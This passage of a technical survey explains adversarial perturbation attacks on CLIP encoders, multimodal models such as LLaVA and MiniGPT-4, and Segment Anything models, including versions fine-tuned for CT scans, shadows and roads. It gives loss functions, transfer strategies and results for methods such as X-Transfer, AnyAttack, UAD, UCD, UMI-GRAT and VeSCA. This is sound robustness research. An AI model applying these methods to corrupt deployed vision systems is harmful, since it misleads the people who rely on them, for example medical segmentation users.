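The loss of accuracy varied widely across the datasets in the classification average. With the pool of 64, it was 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on ImageNet. A perfect classifier reduced to guessing on CIFAR-10 would lose 90%.

Multimodal models lost less, with BLIP-2 the main exception. MiniGPT-4 uses the same image encoder as BLIP-2, but its captions lost only 28.6%. MiniGPT-4 takes larger images, so the pattern had to be enlarged, which may have weakened it, though the two models also differ in their connectors and language models. On a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%, a smaller drop than some earlier attacks caused.

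A perturbation that works on any image is still weaker than one computed for a particular image. PRM, which computes a perturbation for each image, cut LLaVA's caption score by 47% using a single CLIP surrogate and a budget of 8/255. X-Transfer, which uses one perturbation for all images, cut it by 29.6% using 64 encoders and a budget of 12/255. X-Transfer also does much less damage to encoders hardened by adversarial fine-tuning.

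### What makes X-Transfer work

Larger pools helped on most tasks, but with diminishing returns. In classification, going from 16 to 32 encoders added 4.4 points, and going from 32 to 64 added 2.0. Part of the last gain may come from encoders that closely resemble the victim models. For instance, one victim is an EVA-CLIP encoder trained on the LAION-2B dataset, and only the largest pool contains a variant of it trained on the same dataset.

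The selection rule matters less than the pool of encoders. With 16 encoders, picking at random at each step averaged 66.9% in classification. A rule that picks at random half the time and otherwise favours unfooled encoders averaged 69.0%, and the upper-confidence-bound rule averaged 69.2%. Random picking alone achieves 18.5 of the 20.8 points that the upper-confidence-bound rule gains over a single encoder. This suggests that favouring unfooled encoders is not the main reason for X-Transfer's success, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it is.

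The clearer benefit of picking encoders is faster training. X-Transfer used one encoder per step and came close to the best result of an ensemble that used all 16 at every step. Training took about 0.3 days on one graphics card, compared with about 8 days when every step used the full pool.

The simple loss also mattered. When Huang and colleagues used ETU's more elaborate loss with the pool of 16, the average was 48.2%, slightly below ETU's result with one encoder. The training images had a smaller effect. Replacing ImageNet with captioned photographs lowered the average from 69.2% to 65.4%.

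The encoders that the rule picked most often from the largest pool were mainly vision transformers, including some very large ones. Patterns computed on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, but patterns computed on transformers also fooled convolutional encoders.

### What the patterns look like

Untargeted perturbations usually look meaningless to people, but many of X-Transfer's resemble buildings mixed with nonsense lettering. The shapes become clearer as the pool grows, and the clearer patterns also transfer better. Multimodal models often described the perturbed photographs as book or album covers, sometimes with invented titles.

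CLIP's classifications did not match what people see in the patterns. With one pattern added to every image, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of the images in a 100-class dataset as rays (the fish). Its most common labels were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake" in a dataset of dishes, and "cheese factory" in a dataset of scenes.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the building shapes come from the encoders' training data, so they repeated the attack with four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs. The new patterns looked like aerial photographs, even when the attack used only ImageNet images. This fits the idea that a universal pattern depends more on the encoder than on the images used to create it. However, nobody has established why building shapes disrupt encoders trained on web images.

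### AnyAttack's generator

X-Transfer produces one finished pattern. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, instead trained a network that produces a new pattern for any target image. Let $x_t$ be the target image, $x_r$ an unrelated image and $f$ a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder. The generator $F$ takes the target's embedding and returns a perturbation within the budget, and training aims for:

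$$f\left(x_r + F(f(x_t))\right) \approx f(x_t)$$

The generator never receives $x_r$, so the pattern has to work on any image. During training, each pattern is added to five different images. The loss resembles CLIP's, with perturbed images in place of captions. Each perturbed image should match its own target better than it matches the other targets in the batch. Training needs no labels because every training image serves as its own target.

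Most of the computation happens during training. The generator trained for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, using three data-centre graphics cards. It then trained further on a smaller dataset for each kind of task, with two extra encoders as surrogates. After that, a new target takes only one pass through the encoder and generator, with no gradient steps.

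At 16/255, AnyAttack outperformed earlier targeted attacks on most tests, but it seldom fully controlled the output. CLIP ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption of the target first for 14.8% of perturbed images, compared with 6.8% for the best earlier attack. BLIP's captions for the perturbed images scored 13.0 against human descriptions of the targets, while its captions for clean images score about 130. Much of AnyAttack's advantage came from the two extra surrogates. Without them, its caption score on BLIP was 6.1, below the 12.4 of an attack adapted from image classification.

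The target also has to be an image. *VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's public weights, notes that the generator has no built-in way to encode a chosen phrase. X-Transfer's targeted version accepts a sentence but must be trained again for each one. With the pool of 64 and ten target sentences, CLIP encoders matched an average of 80.4% of images to the target sentence rather than to any of the dataset's real categories. Multimodal models reproduced the target only loosely. For example, when the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described a shark flying over a city.

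*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) also trains a separate pattern for each target, which here is an image. It uses an ensemble of encoders and only a small set of source images. This avoids AnyAttack's long initial training, but each new target requires a new optimisation.

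## Does an attack on SAM carry over to other prompts and other versions?

SAM outlines objects without naming them, so an attacker tries to make it outline the wrong pixels, or none at all. Its output also depends on the user's prompt, so a perturbation may have to work with prompts the attacker did not foresee. It may also have to work on versions of SAM with different weights.

### Measuring damage to a mask

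Researchers compare two masks by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A stronger attack gives a lower mean IoU (mIoU) between SAM's masks before and after the attack. Suppose SAM's mask for a cup covers 8 pixels in the clean image and 5 after the attack, with 3 pixels in both. Together the masks cover 8 + 5 − 3 = 10 pixels, so the IoU is 3/10, or 0.3. If the mask for a second prompt disappears, its IoU is 0, and the mIoU for the two prompts is 0.15, or 15%.

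Some studies compare the attacked mask with the model's own mask for the clean image, so a clean image scores 100%. Others compare it with the dataset's annotated masks, and clean images then usually score between 50% and 90%.

### Attack-SAM

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, adapted the signed-gradient update to SAM. SAM gives every pixel a score and includes the pixel in the mask if the score is positive. Attack-SAM removes the mask by pushing the scores down to −10, a typical value for background. If $y_{ij}$ is the score of one pixel in an image of H × W pixels, the attack minimises:

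$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(\max(y_{ij}, -10) + 10\right)^2$$

A pixel with a score of 6 adds 256 to the sum, a pixel at −4 adds 36, and a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. Without the maximum, a pixel at −12 would add 4, and the attack would needlessly raise it back to −10. At 8/255, with full access to SAM, this loss reduced the mIoU to 4.9%, compared with 16.4% without the maximum. Variants of the attack enlarged masks or replaced them. In one example, a click on a dog produced a mask in the shape of a cow.

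In these tests, the attacker knew where the user would click. When the user clicked somewhere else, the mIoU was still 42.3%. SAM normally draws its mask around the clicked point, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that the perturbation worked mainly near the attacked point. Attacking 100 points at once reduced the mIoU for a new click to 12.5%, and attacking 400 reduced it to 9.7%. Perturbations computed on an ImageNet classifier removed some of SAM's masks but left many intact.

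### Attacking a region

Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, tried to hide an object from SAM wherever the user clicks inside a chosen rectangle. Their first method, S-RA, spreads points evenly over the rectangle and averages the Attack-SAM loss over them. On ViT-B, the smallest of the original SAM models, S-RA reduced the mIoU to 3.0% with a perturbation of 2/255, compared with 20.6% for Attack-SAM aimed at the centre of the rectangle.

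Covering more prompts did little to improve transfer between models. When ViT-B was the surrogate and the victim was ViT-H, which is seven times larger, S-RA reduced mIoU to 40.8% at 8/255, not much better than Attack-SAM's 44.0%. A second method, T-RA, reduced it to 9.3%.

T-RA computes the gradient on several altered copies of the image. To make each copy, it adds faint noise to the image, splits the result into frequencies (from coarse shapes to fine texture), multiplies each frequency by a random number close to 1, and reassembles the image. Shen and colleagues argue that different versions of SAM rely on different frequencies, so the altered copies imitate the range of versions that might be attacked. Stronger changes made the attack less effective, probably because they damage the content of the image.

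### Transfer to HQ-SAM, EfficientSAM, FastSAM and MobileSAM

Other developers have published faster or more precise versions of SAM. The table gives the percent mIoU of several victims under T-RA, with SAM's ViT-B as the surrogate. The letters after the names indicate model size.

| Victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM ViT-H | 45.0 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| HQ-SAM (B) | 51.6 | 21.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
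| HQ-SAM (L) | 69.3 | 36.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| HQ-SAM (H) | 71.0 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| FastSAM (S) | 40.1 | 35.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| FastSAM (X) | 67.5 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 58.4 |

HQ-SAM keeps SAM's original weights and adds small components to produce sharper masks. HQ-SAM (B) therefore contains the surrogate's encoder, which makes it easy to attack. The attack was least effective against MobileSAM and the larger FastSAM. Both replace SAM's encoder, MobileSAM with a much smaller network and FastSAM with a convolutional one.

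EfficientSAM's scores hardly change when the perturbation budget grows eightfold, so something other than the perturbation probably explains why it looks like the weakest model. One possible cause is reference masks that EfficientSAM would not reproduce even from a clean image. For MobileSAM and the larger HQ-SAM models, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 made the attack slightly less effective, perhaps because the larger perturbation fitted the surrogate too closely.

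Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's online SAM demo. The attack worked on some of them, though not at every point in the rectangle.

### Unsegment Anything and simulated deformation

Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, wanted to let people publish pictures from which no segmentation model can cut out objects. Such protection has to work with any prompt, but they found that perturbations computed for clicks or boxes had very little effect when the user typed a description instead. They therefore attacked only the image encoder, which runs before any prompt arrives.

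One way to attack SAM is to push its encoder's features away from their clean values, as PRM does with CLIP. This changed the surrogate's features considerably but hardly affected those of another SAM model. Moving the features towards those of a different photograph changed both models to a similar degree. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to SAM being trained without categories. Moving a classifier's features away from one category usually moves them towards another, but SAM's features may move towards something that is meaningless noise to a second model. The features of a real photograph are meaningful to both.

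A randomly chosen photograph may be a poor target, because its structure may be too similar to the original's or its features may be out of reach within the budget. The attack, UAD, builds a target by distorting the original image:

1. It shifts every pixel by its own displacement, does this in several different ways, and joins patches of the results into one picture.
2. It adjusts the displacements to make the structure of the picture as different as possible from the original. A penalty keeps neighbouring pixels moving together, so that each patch still looks natural.
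3. During this process, it repeatedly runs a short trial attack to estimate how close a perturbed image could get to the target, and favours targets within reach.
4. It then fixes the target $\hat{x}$ and computes the perturbation.

If $f$ is the encoder and $x$ the original image, the last step solves:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \cos\left(f(x+\delta), f(\hat{x})\right) - \cos\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right)$$

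The perturbed image still looks like the original, but SAM tends to outline objects as they appear in the distorted version. In one example, the prompt "Marble" selected an area of background where the distorted version showed part of a marble statue.

Lu and colleagues used the ViT-B model, which they call SAM-B, as the surrogate and tested 98,875 annotated masks from 1,000 images at 8/255. The table shows the share of masks whose IoU was below 50%.

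| Attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many points | 24.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 59.9% |
| Features away from the original (TAP) | 29.7% | 17.0% | 14.6% | 60.5% |
| Features towards another photograph (AA) | 32.5% | 21.5% | 19.1% | 65.9% |
| UAD | 43.9% | 26.4% | 23.4% | 70.0% |

UAD was the best of these attacks, but more than three quarters of SAM-H's masks still overlapped the correct ones by at least half. T-RA was tested against the same model at the same budget but on an easier task, so its far stronger results are not directly comparable. It targeted one region and was tested only with clicks inside it, while UAD had to disrupt every annotated object for both clicks and boxes.

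FastSAM's results are hard to interpret because even the weakest attack counted as successful on about 60% of masks. Many of these successes are probably mistakes that FastSAM would also make on clean images. The ten-point difference between the weakest attack and UAD is better evidence of transfer.

Using a larger surrogate did not strengthen the attack on SAM-H. SAM-H's mIoU was 69.0% with either SAM-B or SAM-L as the surrogate, and 68.4% with both.

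### A cross-prompt attack on SAM and SAM 2

*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence as well as an attack on the parts of the encoder's output that matter for both clicks and boxes. To find these parts, the method sets each channel to zero in turn and measures how much the mask changes under each kind of prompt. The attack selects the channels that rank near the top for both and pushes them towards the negatives of their clean values.

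An attack counted as successful only if the IoU fell below 50% for both a click and a box. At 16/255, the new attack succeeded 75.6% of the time on images from SAM's training collection. An attack computed with box prompts reached 44.5%, and one computed with clicks reached only 3.3%. A box is probably harder to overcome because it gives SAM the object's size as well as its position. This may also partly explain why Attack-SAM did so poorly in Lu and colleagues' test, which included boxes.

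The new attack succeeded 36.9% of the time against SAM 2 on the same collection. At 8/255, the rates were 36.2% for SAM and 19.1% for SAM 2. The method was less effective on SAM 2 in these tests, but the results do not show how well a perturbation computed on SAM transfers to SAM 2.

### Universal attacks on SAM and SAM 2

A universal perturbation for SAM has to work with any image and any prompt. In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the usual approach, which starts from the images and tries to spoil their masks, failed to produce one. They instead started from the perturbation and used contrastive learning so that the encoder would represent altered copies of it similarly and other samples differently.

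*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) merges SAM's masks for many random prompts into a single map of the objects in each training image. The attack lowers the pixel scores inside this map and raises them outside it. It also changes fine texture while preserving coarse shapes, because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. A pattern computed from 100 images in SAM's training collection reduced the mIoU on COCO, a separate collection of photographs, from 62.8% to 0.9% for clicks and from 79.0% to 27.4% for boxes.

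SAM 2 withstood DarkSAM much better than SAM did. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that, with a perturbation limit of 10/255, DarkSAM cut SAM's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. On video, SAM 2 uses both the user's prompt from the first frame and its memory of earlier frames to find the object again, so perturbing a single frame in the middle did little damage. Perturbing the earlier frames too, which also corrupts the memory, did much more.

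UAP-SAM2, a universal attack, adds the same pattern to every frame. Its loss trains the pattern to make objects resemble background, to move each frame's features away from their clean values, and to make the features of consecutive frames as dissimilar as possible, so that the model's memory of earlier frames becomes misleading. During training, the attack places a random prompt in each of many small regions of the frame so that the pattern does not depend on one click.

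SAM 2 averages above 76% mIoU on clean data. When the smallest SAM 2 model was prompted with clicks, UAP-SAM2 lowered its average mIoU across three video collections to 37.7%. The best earlier method, a general universal attack, lowered it to 49.0%, and DarkSAM lowered it to 58.8%. Even under UAP-SAM2, the model still recovered a good part of many objects.

### SAM 3 and SAM 3.1

Given a text prompt, SAM 3 first has to decide whether the named concept is in the image. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, designed an attack, UCD, around this decision. The final score of candidate object i is:

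$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

The first factor is the probability that the candidate matches the concept, and the second is the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. The function σ turns a raw score into a probability. SAM 3 keeps candidates that score above a threshold, set to 0.5 in these tests. A candidate with both probabilities at 0.9 scores 0.81 and is kept, but if the second probability falls to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and SAM 3 discards the candidate, however accurate its mask is.

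UCD computes one pattern that lowers the final scores, shrinks and displaces the remaining masks, and changes the encoder's features. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it reduced SAM 3's average precision, a measure of whether the model finds the right objects with accurate masks, from 59.4 to 18.7 across five datasets. Attacking only the probability that the concept is present reduced it to 57.3, and attacking only the match probability reduced it to 37.5. At 4/255, the full attack reduced it only to 56.7.

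Wang and colleagues also recomputed older attacks on SAM 3. DarkSAM had no effect, UAP-SAM2 left a score of 56.8, and Long and colleagues' cross-prompt attack left 47.5. An attack by Xia and colleagues left 21.8, close to UCD's score. But *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* found UAP-SAM2 far more effective, with SAM 3's mIoU on images falling from 81.7% to 11.6%. That study used a different metric and a slightly larger budget, 10/255, but the length of training may matter more. Wang and colleagues gave each attack about 200 updates on 100 images, while the other study's settings amount to about 22,500 updates on 1,500 frames. UAP-SAM2's weak result in the first test may therefore reflect short training more than any resistance in SAM 3. Because both studies recomputed the older attacks, neither comparison shows whether a perturbation made on SAM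 or SAM 2 transfers to SAM 3.

The second study's own attack, AdvPCS, chooses the prompts that are hardest to defeat, including paraphrases of the concept and boxes of different sizes, and under all of them lowers SAM 3's confidence that the object is present. On video, it reduced the mIoU for text prompts from 68.5% to zero. The attack was again least effective against boxes, although it gave them extra weight. On one collection of YouTube videos, the mIoU fell from 85.3% to 6.3% for clicks but only from 88.3% to 39.6% for boxes. On still images from the same collection, the mIoU for boxes fell to 4.2%, so SAM 3's memory of earlier frames may partly protect it on video.

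Because of that memory, an attack on early frames can also worsen segmentation of later, clean frames. When Wang and colleagues added UCD's pattern to only the first frame of a 15-frame clip, average precision on the later frames fell by 4.0 points. Adding it to the first 14 frames lowered average precision on the clean final frame by 10.4 points.

UCD's pattern also worked on SAM 3.1 without further computation. Average precision fell from 45.8 to 13.7, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3. SAM 3.1 is closely related to SAM 3 and makes the same two-part decision about each object, so transferring the attack to it is much easier than transferring it to a model with a new encoder, such as MobileSAM.

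## How is SAM used to attack models fine-tuned from it?

Developers fine-tune SAM to outline organs in CT scans, shadows in photographs, roads in satellite images and camouflaged animals. Attackers often cannot download the fine-tuned model, so the attacks described here use the publicly available SAM encoder it started from as the surrogate.

### What the attacker knows

Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker has SAM's public encoder and the image to perturb, but does not know the victim's weights, training data or task. Most earlier work on transfer attacks assumed that the surrogate and the victim were trained for the same task on similar data. If the victim was trained on private medical scans, the attacker cannot obtain similar data to train a closer surrogate.

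The attacker also has no access to the victim's decoder. Developers usually retrain SAM's prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch, so an attack tuned to the public versions would target parts that the victim no longer has. The attacker therefore tries to change the output of the victim's image encoder. If $f$ is the public encoder and $f_\tau$ is the victim's encoder after fine-tuning on task $\tau$, the attacker wants a large distance between $f_\tau(x+\delta)$ and $f_\tau(x)$, but can compute only the distance between $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$.

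The attacker may also have to guess which size of SAM the developer started from. In Xia and colleagues' tests on the public models, a basic attack computed on ViT-B left an mIoU of 5.2% on ViT-B itself, but 35.0% on the much larger ViT-H. *DarkLLM* (2026) trains a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations, using both CLIP and SAM as surrogates. It also found transfer between different SAM encoders difficult.

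### What adapters and LoRA leave unchanged

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. MedSAM's developers did this to SAM's image encoder and mask decoder, using more than 1.5 million pairs of medical images and masks, according to *SAM2-Aug* (2025). Many developers instead freeze SAM's weights and train a small addition, which takes less computation.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen weight matrix $W$. For an input $y$, the layer then computes:

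$$W'y = Wy + BAy$$

In ViT-B, each token is a vector of 768 numbers, so a matrix that maps it to an output of the same length has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. If $B$ is 768 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 768, they have 12,288 weights in total, about 2% as many. Whatever the training data, the correction $BAy$ can change the output along at most 8 independent directions.

An adapter is a small network that developers insert into a frozen layer to add a learned correction to the layer's output. Some developers keep SAM's entire encoder frozen and train only its mask decoder. According to *ForensicsSAM* (2025), FakeShield and SIDA, which locate forged parts of images, do this. With any of these methods, the attacker has an exact copy of most of the victim encoder's weights and lacks only the additions.

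### How fine-tuning turns the gradient

Even small additions can change the gradient. To show this, Xia and colleagues divide the encoder into m sequential modules. Given input $y$, public module i outputs $f^i(y)$, and its fine-tuned version outputs $f^i(y) + h^i(y)$, where $h^i$ is the change due to fine-tuning. In a layer with LoRA, $h^i$ comes from the term $BAy$.

Let $F_i$ and $H_i$ be the matrices of derivatives of $f^i$ and $h^i$, and let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive modules, so the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the image are:

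$$g_s = \nabla L \, F_m \cdots F_1, \qquad g_v = \nabla L \, (F_m + H_m) \cdots (F_1 + H_1)$$

With two modules, the difference is:

$$g_v - g_s = \nabla L \, (F_2H_1 + H_2F_1 + H_2H_1)$$

Each module's change is multiplied by the other module's derivatives, and the last term combines both changes. Unless these terms cancel out, a step along $g_s$ is not in the best direction for attacking the victim.

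The derivation does not show how large this departure is. It also slightly understates the problem because it evaluates both products at the victim's intermediate values. The attacker has to use the surrogate's values, which differ from the victim's after the first changed module.

Small changes to each layer can weaken the attack substantially if they reinforce one another. Suppose an encoder has 12 layers, and fine-tuning makes each layer turn the gradient by 5 degrees. In the worst case, all the turns are in the same direction and total 60 degrees, so the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients is 0.5. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a step of fixed overall length along the surrogate's gradient would then raise the victim's loss only half as much as a step along the victim's own gradient. If the 12 turns were at right angles to one another, they would add up to only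 about 17 degrees, with a cosine of 0.96.

Xia and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how far a perturbation moved the features in each encoder. On CT scans and shadows, the basic attack moved the features far in the public encoder but much less in the fine-tuned one. On camouflaged objects, the distances were almost the same. Pictures of camouflaged animals are ordinary photographs, and outlining the animal is close to SAM's original task, so fine-tuning probably changed the relevant features less.

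### UMI-GRAT's starting perturbation

UMI-GRAT, an attack by Xia and colleagues, changes both the starting point of the search and the objective it maximises. The search starts from a universal perturbation that the attacker computes in advance on SAM's ViT-H encoder. A weakness that appears in thousands of images is more likely to survive fine-tuning than one that depends on the content of a single image.

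The starting pattern has two aims. It should disrupt the features of most images by itself, and a few further gradient steps on a new image should turn it into a strong attack. From the current pattern δ, the method runs a short optimisation for each aim, which produces the patterns $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. It then moves δ towards their average:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\left(\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} - \delta\right)$$

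The number η sets how far the pattern moves. Suppose the current pattern raises one colour value by 2, and one optimisation changes this to 6 and the other to 4. With η = 1, the new pattern raises the value by their average, 5. This method is a form of meta-learning, which uses training to find a good starting point for later adjustment.

The attacker does this once, using 20,000 images from ImageNet and SAM's training collection. Before attacking a new image, UMI-GRAT adjusts the pattern with one more step, which moves the image's average features towards those of natural photographs. For a CT scan, this step is meant to bring the image closer to those the public encoder was trained on.

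### UMI-GRAT's feature loss

The basic attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed images' features at the end of the encoder. UMI-GRAT adds random amounts of the differences at earlier layers. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the perturbed and clean features after module i, the loss is:

$$L_{GR} = \left\lVert \Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\Delta_i \right\rVert$$

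Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, unrelated to the perturbation budget. The attacker does not know how fine-tuning changed the gradient, so the noise represents many possible changes. A perturbation that keeps raising the loss despite the noise should depend less on the exact gradient of the public encoder.

The noise may also help in a simpler way. If it averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent between layers, the average of the squared loss (using ordinary Euclidean length) is:

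$$\lVert\Delta_m\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2$$

The second term rewards the attack for disturbing the earlier layers, much as PRM does with CLIP. Xia and colleagues did not test whether the benefit comes from this disturbance or from imitating fine-tuning.

UMI-GRAT adds little computing time once the starting pattern exists. On one graphics card, it took 0.36 seconds per image, compared with 0.32 for the basic attack.

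### Results on scans, shadows and camouflage

The medical victim model was a ViT-B version of SAM with LoRA. The shadow and camouflage victims were ViT-H versions with adapters. All three had fully retrained decoders, and every attack used a perturbation budget of 10/255.

Medical studies usually measure overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. The cup masks described earlier, with 8 and 5 pixels and 3 in common, have a Dice score of 6/13, or 46%, compared with an IoU of 30%. For shadows, the balanced error rate is the average of two percentages: the shadow pixels the model misses and the other pixels it wrongly marks as shadow. For camouflage, a structure score compares the mask's shape with that of the correct mask, and a perfect score is 1.

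| Attack | CT scans: Dice | Shadows: error rate | Camouflage: structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Basic method | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| Best other method on each task | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.366 |
| Basic method with universal start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| Basic method with noise-robust loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Full UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

The basic method maximises the feature distance using the signed-gradient update and a running average of past gradients. It halved the medical model's Dice score, while UMI-GRAT left almost no overlap between the model's output and the correct segmentation. This difference is much larger than the variation between runs. In five repetitions on a smaller set of scans, the score averaged 31.35 under the basic method and 2.01 under UMI-GRAT, with standard deviations of 1.11 and 0.28.

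The shadow model's error rate rose nearly ninefold, but a model that found no shadows would have an error rate of 50, so the attacked model still labelled most pixels correctly. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, a method that looks for flat regions of the loss, raised the error rate to 33.98. The same combination averaged 16.41 in the repeated runs on fewer images, so the higher figure may depend heavily on which images the test includes.

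On camouflaged objects, simple methods worked almost as well as UMI-GRAT. On CAMO, another dataset of such objects, an older method that attacks intermediate features did better, lowering the structure score to 0.310 versus 0.329 for UMI-GRAT. This is consistent with the small difference between how the public and fine-tuned encoders respond to these images, which leaves little for UMI-GRAT to correct.

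How much each remedy helped depended on the task. On CT scans, the full attack improved on the basic method by 35.6 points, and the noise-robust loss alone accounted for 34.5 of them. On shadows, the two remedies together raised the error rate by 8.2 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects. On camouflaged objects, the improvement was very small, and nearly all of it came from the universal start.

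Xia and colleagues conclude that the loss matters most when the new task differs greatly from SAM's original task, and that the starting pattern matters most when the two tasks are similar. However, the starting pattern came from ViT-H, which the shadow and camouflage models also use, while the medical model uses ViT-B. This mismatch may partly explain why the pattern had little effect on CT scans.

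In tests on the public models, UMI-GRAT also did not outperform the basic method with every surrogate. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it cut ViT-H's mIoU to 15.4%, compared with 35.0% for the basic method. With ViT-L, it cut ViT-H's mIoU to 28.7%, compared with 25.1% for the basic method.

### How VeSCA searches for a region

UMI-GRAT produces one perturbation per image, and that perturbation may lie outside the region that fools the victim. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead look for a whole region of perturbations that work on the public encoder, drawing on Tramèr and colleagues' finding that the regions that fool different models can overlap. Their attack, VeSCA, then picks one perturbed image from the region at random.

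The region consists of simplexes. A simplex with three corners is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron. Here each corner is a perturbed version of the same image. If the corners are $x_0, \ldots, x_{M-1}$, every point in the simplex is a mixture:

$$x = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} w_m x_m, \qquad w_m \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} w_m = 1$$

If every corner stays within the perturbation budget, every mixture does too. For example, an equal mixture of corners that change a colour value by +10, −4 and +6 changes it by +4.

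VeSCA looks for a simplex S that solves:

$$\max_S \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\rVert\right] + \lambda\log V(S)$$

The first term is the average feature distance over the simplex, which the attack estimates from random points. In the second term, $V(S)$ is the simplex's volume (or area, for a triangle), and λ is its weight.

Without the volume term, the corners could all gather around one strong perturbation. A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) has an area of 6, whose natural logarithm is about 1.8. Moving the last corner to (0, 0.1) reduces the area to 0.2 and the logarithm to about −1.6. The penalty keeps growing as the triangle becomes flatter, so the attack has to find corners that are both effective and well separated.

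VeSCA builds each simplex one corner at a time. A new corner starts at the centre of the existing ones, and the attack optimises it while keeping the others fixed. The final region combines four tetrahedra, whose first corners come from different rearrangements of one initial perturbed image. Each tetrahedron has three dimensions, while an image at SAM's input size has more than three million colour values. VeSCA can therefore explore only a tiny part of the space that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

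### Alignment with 40 SAM training images

The first corner matters because the attack builds the rest of the region from it. Qin and colleagues argue that SAM's gradients may be misleading on images unlike its training data. To correct for this, they average the encoder's features over 40 images from SAM's training collection. If $\bar f$ is this average, the first corner solves:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_1 - \lVert f(x+\delta)-\bar f\rVert_1$$

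The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute differences. The first term moves the features away from those of the clean image, and the second moves them towards those of the training images. Random samples of more than 40 images gave stable results on the shadow task, so VeSCA needs far fewer images than UMI-GRAT's 20,000.

UAD's loss has a similar form. VeSCA's alignment may help for the reason Lu and colleagues gave for using a target, whether or not it makes the public encoder's gradients more reliable.

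### Results on shadows, roads and Grounded SAM

Qin and colleagues tested VeSCA at 10/255 on four kinds of system. SAM-Road extracts road networks from satellite images and is measured by recall, the share of the true network that it finds. Grounded SAM, measured by average precision, uses a separate detector to find objects from a text description and passes their locations to SAM, which draws the masks.

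| Attack | Shadows: error rate | Camouflage (CAMO): structure score | Roads: recall | Grounded SAM: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.847 | 67.9% | 51.3% |
| Attack-SAM | 1.43 | 0.658 | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| Basic method | 3.01 | 0.372 | 34.1% | 42.1% |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.335 | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.316 | 20.0% | 28.9% |

VeSCA did best on every task. UMI-GRAT's error rate on shadows was almost the same as in Xia and colleagues' own test, which supports their findings.

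The 12.7% improvement that Qin and colleagues highlight is relative, and it is the largest among the tasks. On roads, recall fell to 20.045% under VeSCA and 22.964% under UMI-GRAT, a difference of 2.9 percentage points, or 12.7% of 22.964. VeSCA removed 70% of the clean recall, compared with 66% for UMI-GRAT.

Most of VeSCA's advantage on shadows seems to come from alignment with training images. Without alignment, three ways of altering the initial image gave error rates between 5.2 and 6.3. Alignment alone raised the rate to 11.5, and combining it with the best of the three gave the full 13.2. Starting from UMI-GRAT's universal pattern instead gave 10.8. All these versions used the simplexes, so the comparison does not show how much the search for a region contributes.

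The region appears fairly uniform. Qin and colleagues compared the perturbation at its centre with random ones from elsewhere in the region. On most measures, the random ones were less than 10% weaker. The loss was larger for an earlier method that draws perturbations from a bell-shaped distribution.

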